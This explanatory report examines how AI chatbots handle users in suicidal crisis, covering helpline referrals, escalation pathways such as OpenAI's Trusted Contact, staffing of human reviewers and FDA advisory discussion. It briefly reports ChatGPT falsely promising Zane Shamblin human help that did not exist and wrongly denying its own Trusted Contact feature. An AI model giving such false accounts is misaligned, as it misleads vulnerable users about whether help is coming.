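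The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and several of its 14 authors have an interest in the conclusion. Seven work or recently worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and supported the work. Two are employed by LivingWorks, which sells training in suicide prevention skills. The paper also suggests that governments protect developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which would benefit companies like Microsoft. These interests don't make the reasoning wrong, and a company worried only about lawsuits might well prefer that its chatbot give just a helpline number.

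Kaveladze and colleagues also want a chatbot to explain that trained people are more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when necessary even if the user objects. They limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents. The two sides differ on one factual question, whether more conversation makes a person more or less likely to contact a human. The most common answer in the Koko trial, "I just want to chat", fits both views, because it suggests that a phone number doesn't offer what many people want and that many would happily stay in the chat.

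A trial could randomly assign users to a referral that ends the conversation, a referral followed by ordinary conversation, or a referral followed by questions about what is stopping them from seeking help, and then compare how many in each group had spoken to another person by the next day. No such trial seems to exist. A company would have to design it very carefully, since some participants would be in danger.

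In the meantime, most companies seem to have chosen to let the conversation continue. All but the three most persistent chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The clearest case of a conversation being cut off is in DistressBench, where Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter. The empty replies occurred in 34.2% of the conversations with a pattern of escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. They gave the user neither a conversation nor a phone number, an outcome neither side of the dispute would defend. The rate of empty replies fell to 1.7% in the next version, Claude Fable 5.1.

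### The chatbot as a bridge to a person

The main study of what people do after such a conversation, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), is small. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot, most often ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. About a third of the respondents had no professional or friend available at the time, and one clinician noted that crises can happen outside therapists' office hours. Some respondents feared that people would judge them (33%) or did not want to be a burden (26%), and many just wanted to vent.

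Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers call a positive action: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Another 16% went to sleep. One respondent, who called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge", had calmed down enough to ring their regular therapist in the morning.

None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person found the repeated advice so frustrating that they gave up and went to bed. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. But the result fits the low uptake found elsewhere, and it suggests that referring users to their own therapist or a friend may be more realistic than referring them to a stranger on a crisis line. Ajmani and colleagues therefore recommend that a chatbot help the user choose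 a person to contact and work out what to say.

The 60% figure is weak evidence that chatbots cause people to seek help, because the study had no comparison group. Some respondents might have called their therapist anyway, perhaps sooner. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation, which probably attracted people already inclined to seek help, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. People who died or came to serious harm could not take part. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot, so most of the sample was in a different kind of crisis from Dana's. The study also isn't independent support for Kaveladze and colleagues, because all ten of its researchers co-wrote that paper too.

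Ajmani and colleagues see a risk of over-reliance. One respondent was embarrassed to admit regularly using a chatbot to get out of bed and through daily tasks. The researchers suggest that a chatbot should monitor for repeated crises and long avoidance of other people, and then steer the user towards human company. They acknowledge that no validated way to measure this kind of dependence exists. A chatbot that works as a bridge to other people on one night could become a substitute for them if the user came back every night and never called anyone.

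In Dana's case, a bridging conversation might begin after she refuses to ring a crisis line. The chatbot asks what puts her off, and she says she doesn't want the police at her door. It tells her how rarely that happens and asks whether there is anyone she would rather talk to. She mentions her sister but doesn't want to wake her, so together they write a two-line message asking her sister to ring. This takes several minutes and requires Dana to keep answering. Ajmani and colleagues caution that such conversations may not be suitable when someone needs help immediately, and they don't settle how a chatbot should recognise that moment. If Dana writes that she is about to act, the chatbot should urge her to contact emergency services or someone nearby at once, but she still has to make the call herself.

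## Passing a conversation or an alert to a human

Dana has to make the call herself because nobody else knows she is in danger. An escalation pathway brings in another person, either by connecting her to them or by alerting them about her. The company that runs the chatbot has to make most of the decisions about the pathway long before that night.

### The parts of an escalation pathway

A complete pathway has nine parts:

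1. The trigger starts the pathway. It may be a message that a classifier flags, a button that the user presses or a report from a worried friend.
2. The threshold is how serious the danger must look before the service does more than offer a phone number.
3. A second check, usually by a trained person, removes false alarms.
4. A message tells the user what the service is doing, ideally before it contacts anyone.
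5. A recipient takes the case. This may be a crisis counsellor, a clinician, a relative or a friend.
6. Some information passes to the recipient, who needs enough to act on, though not the whole conversation.
7. A time limit applies to each stage.
8. A fallback covers the case where nobody answers.
9. Follow-up means that someone finds out what happened and checks on the person again.

Improving one part of the process often makes another worse. A second check reduces false alarms but delays real alerts, and a detailed alert helps the recipient but may discourage users from enrolling. A California Assembly analysis describes a two-step threshold in a bill called the PAUSE Act. The first statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others would trigger a warning and a referral to 988, and a second would trigger a further response. Waiting for a second statement guards against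 misreading a single sentence, but some people will make only one.

Designers can easily forget to include a fallback, because a pathway looks complete without one. In the Sona study, the fallback was a county crisis service, which the clinician could try when the emergency contact did not answer.

### Warm handoffs and notifications

A warm handoff differs from a notification most when something goes wrong. If no counsellor accepts a handoff, the service can see this at once, keep the conversation going and try someone else. After sending a notification, the service may never learn whether anyone read it.

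The evidence that handoffs work better than passive referrals is encouraging but indirect. In the research on adolescents that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, human providers made the handoffs, and the patients were not necessarily in an acute crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can make a "warm" handoff.

The low uptake of helpline referrals gives some further support for handoffs, because a handoff would spare people the step where most of them stop. But some people would refuse a handoff too, such as the many Koko users who just wanted to chat. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing a handoff from a chatbot with a phone number from the same chatbot.

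A handoff from a chatbot would probably need the user's agreement, an available counsellor and a short summary that the user can read and correct. With the summary, the user would not have to repeat their story from the start. The chatbot would stay in the conversation until the counsellor had sent a first message.

### The parental alerts that came first

OpenAI's first alerts to people outside the conversation went to parents. In September 2025, the company began letting parents and teenagers link their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is then notified, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*.

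If the system detects signs of acute distress in the chats of a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, a small trained team reviews them and may alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification. At launch, OpenAI expected these alerts to arrive within hours of the flag and said it was working to shorten the delay. Parents cannot read the conversations and, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, get only the information they need to support the teenager. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to other situations in which a teenager may urgently need an adult, such as when the company bans the teenager's account for violent activity.

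There is little independent evidence on how reliably the alerts work. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* reports a test in which no alerts arrived, but BrightCanary sells a rival monitoring app.

### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact applies the same idea to adults, but the user chooses who is notified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) describes the steps.

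The user names one adult as a contact in the settings. That person gets an invitation explaining the role, and the feature stays off unless they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can name someone else. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

After that, nothing happens unless an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person first, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they also see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or the ChatGPT app. OpenAI says that every alert has this human review first and that it aims to complete reviews in under an hour.

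The alert gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and contains no part of the chat. It asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do that. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, that the system may have misread the conversation and that they should call emergency services or a helpline if they fear for the person's immediate safety.

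OpenAI also promises not to show a conversation to a reviewer or send an alert unless the user has received the message about a possible alert. Nobody would contact Dana's sister without Dana first being told that it might happen. But a user who wants no interference may stop writing after seeing the message.

The reviewers decide whether to send an alert but do not talk to the user, so the first human to speak to Dana would be her sister. From the alert, her sister would learn that suicide had come up, but not that Dana had written about being unsafe tonight or where Dana was. Users can probably accept such a short message in advance more easily than one that quotes them, but the contact would find it hard to tell from it whether this is an emergency or a bad evening.

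OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to begin gently, ask plainly about suicide if they are worried, and help the person reach a helpline or a professional. If the person does not answer, the contact should try another way of reaching them, consider asking someone else to check, and call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. Before the conversation ends, the contact should agree a time to speak again. A friend or relative is therefore responsible for both the fallback and the follow-up. Each account can have only one contact, so OpenAI has no second person to alert.

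The reviewers' workload limits how sensitive the trigger can be. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had set up a contact, and that OpenAI's system flagged conversations as often as the imaginary detector described earlier, which raised 11,410 flags a week per million users. Ten million enrolled users would then produce

10 × 11,410 = 114,100 flags a week

or about 680 an hour. If each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 113 reviewers at work at every hour of the day and night just to keep pace. A small team can manage only if far fewer people have enrolled or the system flags far fewer conversations. A stricter trigger would keep the reviews fast but miss more people.

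### A feature that few users hear about

The number of people who have enrolled is unknown. An OpenAI spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. OpenAI also does not seem to have published how many alerts it has sent, how often reviewers meet the one-hour target or what happened to the users afterwards.

For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee examined how people learn about Trusted Contact. She already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account. The app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When the colleague asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only when Chatterjee insisted.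 This was the reverse of the error in Zane Shamblin's case, where ChatGPT told him about human help that allegedly did not exist.

Raila said that the feature did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode. When a user is typing and seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot "may" suggest setting up a contact. That is late, because a person in crisis then has to open the settings and enter someone's email address, and the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

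Some people at risk do want this kind of feature. Ursula Whiteside's organisation runs peer support groups for people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members asked for something very similar, a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Whiteside tried the set-up and found it quite simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. But people in her groups already talk about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, thought that people who have never told anyone might be more reluctant. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and naming a contact may feel like adding to it. Sophie Rottenberg hid her distress even from her therapist, and might well have named nobody.

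Low enrolment could limit the benefit more than any other weakness. As a rough model, the share of users in danger whose contact hears in time is the product of four shares:

enrolled × flagged × confirmed by a reviewer × alert read in time

With invented values of 5%, 80%, 90% and 50%, the result is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.018, or about 2 users in 100. Perfect detection, perfect reviewers and contacts who were always available would raise it only to 5 in 100. Doubling enrolment would double the result, and asking people to enrol when they open an account might achieve part of that increase.

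### What other companies have added

In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that offered direct human support. Since then, several companies have made it easier to reach a human or have begun to alert one, but none of the large ones appears to have introduced a warm handoff.

Google has perhaps come closest to passing a conversation to a human. In April, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced in *An update on our mental health work* that Gemini would show a "one-touch" panel when a conversation suggests a suicidal crisis. The user can chat with, call or text a crisis hotline from the panel, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. The user doesn't have to find and dial a number, which may matter a great deal to someone who is exhausted. This is still a referral, because the user has to press the button and explain everything again. Google also pledged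 $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines, which will need more staff if more people contact them.

Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported in November on unreleased text in Google's Android app warning children that a parent will be told if Gemini detects chats related to hurting oneself. Google may never release the feature. Schenck wondered whether the warning would stop teenagers from confiding in Gemini, which would leave parents knowing even less.

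Meta introduced alerts to parents in July. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. A person reviews each flagged chat. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway, accepting that this will sometimes worry parents without cause. A low threshold is easier to defend for children than for adults, but an alert can also do harm when a teenager's distress comes from trouble at home. The Next Web (2026) reports that the alert does not include the teenager's exact message. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive it, at first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about Meta AI users of any age. In 2025, it contacted them more than 19,000 times over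 posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Anthropic relies on referral. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that leads to local helplines and to a free safety plan tool from Koko, which takes about five minutes. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation. After the banner appears, it does not reappear for about two hours. If Dana dismissed it after her remark about her family, she would not see it again a few minutes later when she wrote that she might not be safe, though Claude's reply could still recommend help. Anthropic's published protocol mentions separate internal procedures for concerns that reach its staff in other ways, such as a third-party report, but does not describe what the staff can then do.

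The companion app Pi also sends users to local crisis services, according to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025). Character.AI decided in late 2025 to phase out chats for teenagers, which prevents harmful replies but does not put a teenager in crisis in touch with a human. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media argued that the company should do more to connect distressed young people with clinicians or telehealth appointments.

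### Dana's night, minute by minute

Suppose Dana uses ChatGPT and named her sister as her trusted contact a few months ago. The times below are invented, but the steps follow OpenAI's description.

| Time | What happens | Who knows, apart from Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Dana writes about losing her job | Nobody |
| 1:06 | She adds that her family would be better off without her, which is too vague to start a review | Nobody |
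| 1:14 | She writes that she may not be safe tonight. The system flags the conversation, and ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her sister and suggests ways to contact her now | Nobody |
| 1:50 | A reviewer opens the case | The reviewer |
| 2:00 | The reviewer sees a serious concern, and OpenAI sends an email and a text | The reviewer |
| 2:01 | The sister's phone lights up on silent | The reviewer |
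| 6:45 | The sister wakes, reads the alert and rings Dana | The reviewer and the sister |

OpenAI has met its target with 14 minutes to spare, but the sister hears about the danger five and a half hours after the flag. The target covers only the review, not the time until a human reaches the user. OpenAI warns that a contact may not be available right away and that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, so a user in immediate danger should call a crisis line or emergency services rather than wait for the alert.

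The message at 1:14 is the quickest useful step, because Dana sees it while she is still typing. A call to her sister then is more likely than a text to wake her, and the sister can hear how Dana is and ask where she is. Dana could also agree with her sister beforehand that alerts from ChatGPT should sound at night, which might save more time than a faster review.

With a warm handoff, Dana might agree at 1:15 to talk to a counsellor and be reading the counsellor's first message at 1:18, if one is free. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* says that helplines can be busy and advises users to keep trying or to switch to text or chat. A handoff therefore needs its own time limit, after which the chatbot tells Dana that nobody has joined yet and offers her another option.

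### How long people have

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how long suicidal crises last. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients of a university hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. They asked how much time had passed between the first suicidal thought of that episode and the attempt, and between the decision and the attempt.

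Other researchers have asked similar questions. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter project, summarises a 2001 study by Simon and colleagues of people who had nearly died. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, covers people in India.

| Study | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | First thought of the episode to attempt | 10 minutes or less for 47.6% |
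| Deisenhammer and colleagues | Decision to attempt | 10 minutes or less for 74.4% |
| Simon and colleagues | Decision to attempt | Less than 5 minutes for 24%, an hour or less for another 47% |
| Kattimani and colleagues | The whole suicidal process | Median of 30 minutes, with the middle half between 5 and 120 minutes |

In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, a 2026 interview study, 12 of 15 people who had attempted suicide also described their decision as sudden. ScienceAlert reports that in a study by Ricardo Cáceda and colleagues, the time from decision to attempt fell into two clusters, one under five minutes and one over three hours. People in a suicidal crisis also felt time pass very slowly, so an hour's wait for an answer may feel much longer to the user than to the reviewer.

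All these figures come from people who survived and reconstructed the timing afterwards. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that patients may consciously or unconsciously play down or exaggerate what they did. Their sample was small, and the minutes before a fatal attempt may differ. Still, studies from several countries have found that many people act within an hour of deciding, and some within minutes.

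### Which crises an alert could reach

An alert with a one-hour review would not necessarily come too late for the 71% in the study by Simon and colleagues. The study measured time from the decision to attempt suicide, while OpenAI's hour starts when the system flags a message. Someone may write about suicidal thoughts days before deciding anything, or never write about them at all.

If a person shows the first sign only after deciding to attempt suicide and then acts within minutes, an alert of this kind will not bring help in time. A live handoff might reach a few of these people. The others need help that is already in place, either someone in the room or a safety plan that has made lethal means harder to reach.

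An alert has a real chance of working when a crisis lasts for hours. Such crises may also be more dangerous. In the Austrian study, patients whose suicidal process had lasted more than ten minutes scored an average of 17.2 on a scale of suicidal intent, compared with 13.1 for the other patients. Zane Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT went on for more than four hours. If he had agreed to name a contact, an alert after an early sign might have reached that person while Shamblin was still writing.

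The Austrian study also gives a good reason to alert friends and relatives. During the suicidal process, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with another person, usually by phone and mostly with a partner, relative or friend. Only 16 of the 63 told that person they wished to die. Many people close to someone in crisis may therefore be talking to them that day without knowing what to ask, and they could learn what to ask from an alert.

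Passing a conversation or an alert to a human is most likely to help when the danger builds up over weeks or longer. *The forever decision* (2024), a qualitative study of people who survived a suicide attempt, found that the suicidal process often spans years and that those around them had rarely talked openly with them about the wish to die. In a case like Rottenberg's, it makes no difference for most of that time whether a review takes ten minutes or a day.

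But early signs are also the faintest, and a system that alerts contacts only about serious safety concerns will miss most of them. Lowering the threshold would send many more alerts about people who are only sad or tired, and contacts might start to ignore the alerts. A chatbot can help during this earlier period without alerting anyone. It could ask Dana on a calm afternoon whom she would want to hear from on a bad night, and suggest that she and her sister write a safety plan together.

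## Human supervision of digital mental health services

Human supervision is in place even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike an escalation pathway, which starts with an alarm. How much supervisors can help someone like Dana depends mainly on when they see her conversation with the chatbot.

### Before, during or after the reply

A supervisor can approve each reply before the chatbot sends it, watch conversations live with the power to take over, or audit them afterwards. Designers often describe someone who approves replies as "in the loop" and someone who watches live as "on the loop".

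| Position | What it can prevent in an acute crisis | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each reply | A harmful or false reply reaching Dana | Harm while she waits for an answer | Staff time for every reply |
| Watching live | A bad conversation continuing | The first bad reply | Trained staff at every hour |
| Auditing afterwards | Nothing that night, but perhaps the same fault in later conversations | Everything that happens to Dana before the audit | Some staff time, and strangers reading private conversations |

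Having a human approve each reply before it is sent offers the most control. In the Shamblin case, a reviewer would have stopped the false promises of human help, knowing that no human was coming. But approval is slow. If a reviewer needs one minute for each reply and five users are writing at once, one of them may wait five minutes for an answer, and that silence could feel like abandonment. A trained reviewer could also write many of the replies almost as quickly as check them, so approval makes most sense when a counsellor is already running the conversation and the AI only drafts replies.

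A supervisor watching a conversation live sees a bad reply at about the same time as the user. They cannot unsend it, but if they have the power to take over, they can correct it, ask the question the chatbot failed to ask, or phone a relative of the user. A supervisor who can only file a report is doing an audit, however quickly they read. Nobody can follow thousands of conversations at once, so in a large service software has to pick which ones the supervisor opens, and the supervisor never sees the cases it misses.

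An audit cannot help the person whose conversation it covers, but it needs far fewer people. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in a thousand. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one such failure is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 conversations and 95% for 3,000. A small team can therefore discover a fairly rare fault within weeks, as long as it reads a random sample and not, as in the Ash audit, only the conversations that software has flagged.

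### How staff monitored the Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot for mental health treatment and trained it on material written by experts in cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms in all three groups fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

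Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Dartmouth team, described the supervision to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), a classifier looked for signs of a crisis and triggered escalation options. Staff also read every message in near real time, including those the classifier had not flagged, and assessed risk when needed.

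Staff monitoring Therabot stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. Participants had probably already read these replies, since staff did not approve messages in advance.

Supervising the Therabot trial took a lot of reading for few interventions. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. Staff intervened or made a correction about once every 930 messages. If reading a message and its reply takes 30 seconds, the whole trial required about 217 hours of reading, or 54 hours a week. A service with a million equally active users would need 540,000 hours a week, or 18,000 people each reading for 30 hours.

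The trial tested Therabot with a team of readers supporting it, so a company that released the same chatbot without the readers could not claim the trial's safety record. It is also impossible to tell how many of the 15 interventions prevented harm, because nobody knows what those participants would have done without them.

### How Crisis Text Line decides whom to answer first

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, uses software to set the order in which texters are answered. The software estimates each texter's risk from their opening messages, using patterns in earlier conversations, and moves those at highest estimated risk to the front of the queue. A trained volunteer then does the counselling, while paid supervisors with mental health qualifications watch live and can advise or step in.

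An invented example shows how much the order in which volunteers answer matters. Twenty people are waiting for five volunteers, and each conversation lasts 45 minutes, so a volunteer becomes free every nine minutes on average. If the volunteers answer in order of arrival, the last person waits three hours. If the software recognises that this person is in the greatest danger and moves them to the front of the queue, the wait falls to about nine minutes without any extra volunteers.

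The software can also wrongly put someone at the back of the queue. That person may wait longer than three hours, because new texters with higher scores keep going ahead. A service can limit this by moving people up the queue as they wait. A ranking error is usually less serious than a chatbot failing to flag someone at risk, because the texter still reaches a human if they can keep waiting, while the chatbot user may never reach one.

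Crisis Text Line can work this way because everyone in its queue has asked for a human, which most people who write to a general-purpose chatbot have not done. The company that runs the chatbot could still rank the conversations its system flags, so that reviewers read the most urgent ones first.

### AI services with clinicians on call

Some purpose-built services, such as Sona, let the AI run the conversation and have clinicians available to step in when needed. At Gray Sky AI, a licensed counsellor intervenes when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. The company's chief executive, Chase Chick, told the FDA committee that the "human in the loop" should always be a licensed clinician when an AI product gives any healthcare-related support.

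Unpacked is a service from the London company Limbic for Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in scheduled 20-minute phone calls, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic says in an announcement carried by City AM that licensed clinicians supervise each patient's care from beginning to end.

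Scheduled calls make supervision much easier, because the company knows when patients will be talking and can have a clinician on duty then. But a patient who has a crisis between sessions, such as at one in the morning, would need other cover.

Patients in Britain's National Health Service used an earlier Limbic product, a chatbot called Limbic Care, alongside treatment. The company's release, Business Wire's *First Real-World Multisite Study Shows GenAI-Powered Mental Health Treatment Outperforms Standard*, reports that patients with the chatbot attended 42% more therapy sessions and had a 25% higher recovery rate. Comparisons made in ordinary care can overstate a product's benefit if more motivated patients are more likely to use it. Recovery from depression or anxiety is also different from safety in a crisis. No service of this kind seems to have shown that its clinicians prevent suicide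 attempts. Because attempts are rare, proving it would take a very large trial.

### How many reviewers a large service would need

Clinicians on call are practical for a service with a few thousand patients. For a general-purpose chatbot, the number of staff needed depends on how many conversations they must read and for how long.

Suppose that 900 million people use a chatbot each week, that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a human spends ten minutes reviewing each of these cases once. Suppose also that each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, which leaves time for breaks, training and discussing hard cases.

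900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000 people

1,350,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 225,000 hours

225,000 ÷ 30 = 7,500 reviewers

That is a large workforce, but a large company could hire it. However, no system can pick out exactly those 1.35 million people. The hypothetical detector from the earlier calculation, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would correctly flag 1,282,500 of them and wrongly flag 8,986,500 others. Reviewing all 10.27 million flags would take about 1.7 million hours a week, so the company would need about 57,000 reviewers. With a billion users, it would need about 63,000.

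At an illustrative rate of $40 per hour of review, the 7,500 reviewers would cost about $470 million a year and the 57,000 about $3.6 billion. False alarms account for most of the difference.

Ten minutes may also be too short. It is enough to read the last part of a conversation, but Sophie Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. If each review took half an hour, to allow for finding earlier signs, every figure would triple. The estimates cover only reading, and talking to the users would take far longer.

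### What a second automated check saves and loses

A company can put a second, slower program between the detector and the reviewers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this program keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false ones.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 1,282,500 | 8,986,500 | 10,269,000 | About 57,000 |
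| After the second check | 1,218,375 | 898,650 | 2,117,025 | About 11,800 |

The second check reduces the workforce by four fifths, and more than half of the remaining flags are now correct. But it discards the flags for 64,125 people who had shown signs of suicidal planning or intent. The first detector had already missed 67,500. Together the two programs miss almost 10% of the people the service was trying to find.

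Those 64,125 are unlikely to be a random selection. The second program reads the same text as the first, so it will probably drop the people who wrote indirectly, used slang or expressed their distress as a joke. It also can't recover anyone the first program missed, because it only receives what the first one flagged. To find more people, a company needs a check that runs in parallel and reads unflagged conversations too, as Ash's conversational model does. The additional flags give reviewers more work.

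The company can measure part of the loss fairly easily. In this example, about 8 in every 1,000 discarded flags are real, so six reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen discards a week would regularly find some and learn what the program overlooks. The conversations that the first detector never flagged are much harder to check. Only about one in 13,000 of those users is at risk, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

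### Nights, tired reviewers and deference to the machine

A service with enough staff may still have nobody available when a user needs help. Therabot's users wrote more at times associated with being unwell, such as the middle of the night, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). A team that worked only office hours would not read many of the most worrying messages until morning.

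Night cover is especially expensive for small services. A week has 168 hours, so if each reviewer is on duty for 30 hours a week, keeping one on duty at all times takes 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 people, even if the service has only a hundred users. A lone reviewer also needs meal breaks and can deal with only one crisis at a time. Keeping two on duty at all times would take at least 11 people.

Reviewers also get tired. With the first detector alone, a reviewer who handles six flags an hour would see 180 a week, of which about 22 would be correct. After so many false alarms, reviewers can easily start skimming. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA committee that people often ignore alerts when there are too many. Adding the second automated check makes the work less monotonous but harder to bear, since more than 100 of the people a reviewer reads about each week would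 be in real distress.

Another weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it properly. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA committee, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome it and that regulators may have to limit what non-human systems are allowed to do. The discussion was about users, but reviewers can develop the same bias, especially when the software is usually right.

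A simple model shows how much protection this removes. Suppose staff are supposed to read every conversation, as in the Therabot trial. The software misses a share m of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who reads carefully misses a share h, but in a share d of cases the reviewer simply accepts the software's verdict. If the errors are independent, the share of dangerous conversations that both miss is

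m × (d + (1 − d) × h)

If the software misses 5% of crises (m) and a reviewer judging independently misses 10% of those (h), together they miss 0.5%. If the reviewer defers to the software in 80% of cases, they miss 4.1%, only slightly fewer than the software alone. The company pays for nearly the same number of staff either way. It could discourage deference by hiding the software's rating until reviewers have recorded their own, and by mixing in test conversations for which the right answer is already known.

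Companies may try to cover the night by employing reviewers in a time zone where it is daytime. But these reviewers may not recognise a regional expression for wanting to die, or know which local crisis services answer at night and how the local police treat people in distress. Saltz and Leibowicz cite World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. Yet the workshop they wrote their primer for focused on English and the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

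A company can also advertise human oversight while employing too few people to provide it. When a committee member, Dr Liran, asked how to prevent this, Chick replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that those professionals should answer for any failure. This accountability might make clinicians refuse impossible caseloads, but it could also leave an individual clinician blamed for staffing levels the company chose.

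### What the FDA's advisers said in November 2025

The committee that heard Jacobson and Chick, which advises the FDA on digital health, met on November 6, 2025, to discuss medical devices that use generative AI to diagnose or treat mental health conditions. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover broadly available AI tools, which include the chatbots that most people in crisis use.

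The FDA asked the members to imagine an AI therapist that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy. The members saw benefits, including shorter waits and earlier recognition of patients who need more care. They wanted testing to proceed in steps, starting with clinician oversight, and trials to report how often the device misses a safety event.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds some practical safeguards. A clinician should examine the patient before prescribing the device and agree in advance on what to do if symptoms get worse. Developers could add a "single tap" button that connects the patient to further help, including emergency services. The prescriber should also be able to see how the patient uses the device.

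The panel members became more cautious as the hypothetical device became more independent. One version would be sold without a prescription and would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. Members thought trials might have to show that it performs as well as a device with human involvement, and they considered current AI unable to detect suicidality reliably enough for that role. For children and adolescents, they wanted continuous clinician oversight even when a doctor had prescribed the device. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the panel was hesitant to recommend the technology without clinician oversight for higher-risk patients, including those at risk of suicide.

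Speakers disagreed about products marketed as wellness tools. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that products like Ash can remain low risk under existing guidance and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, head of the health research nonprofit NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her point is stronger when suicide is involved. Dana began with a lost job, and within minutes she needed the kind of oversight the committee wanted for a medical device.

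### What the FDA has done since

The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The agency has not turned it into rules on supervision but has taken two relevant steps.

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began accepting applications for its TEMPO pilot, which covers several conditions, including depression and anxiety. Companies in the pilot can offer devices that the agency has not yet authorised while they collect data on how well the devices work. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires that patients use the devices alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The eligibility criteria set no ratio of clinicians to patients and no time limit for a response.

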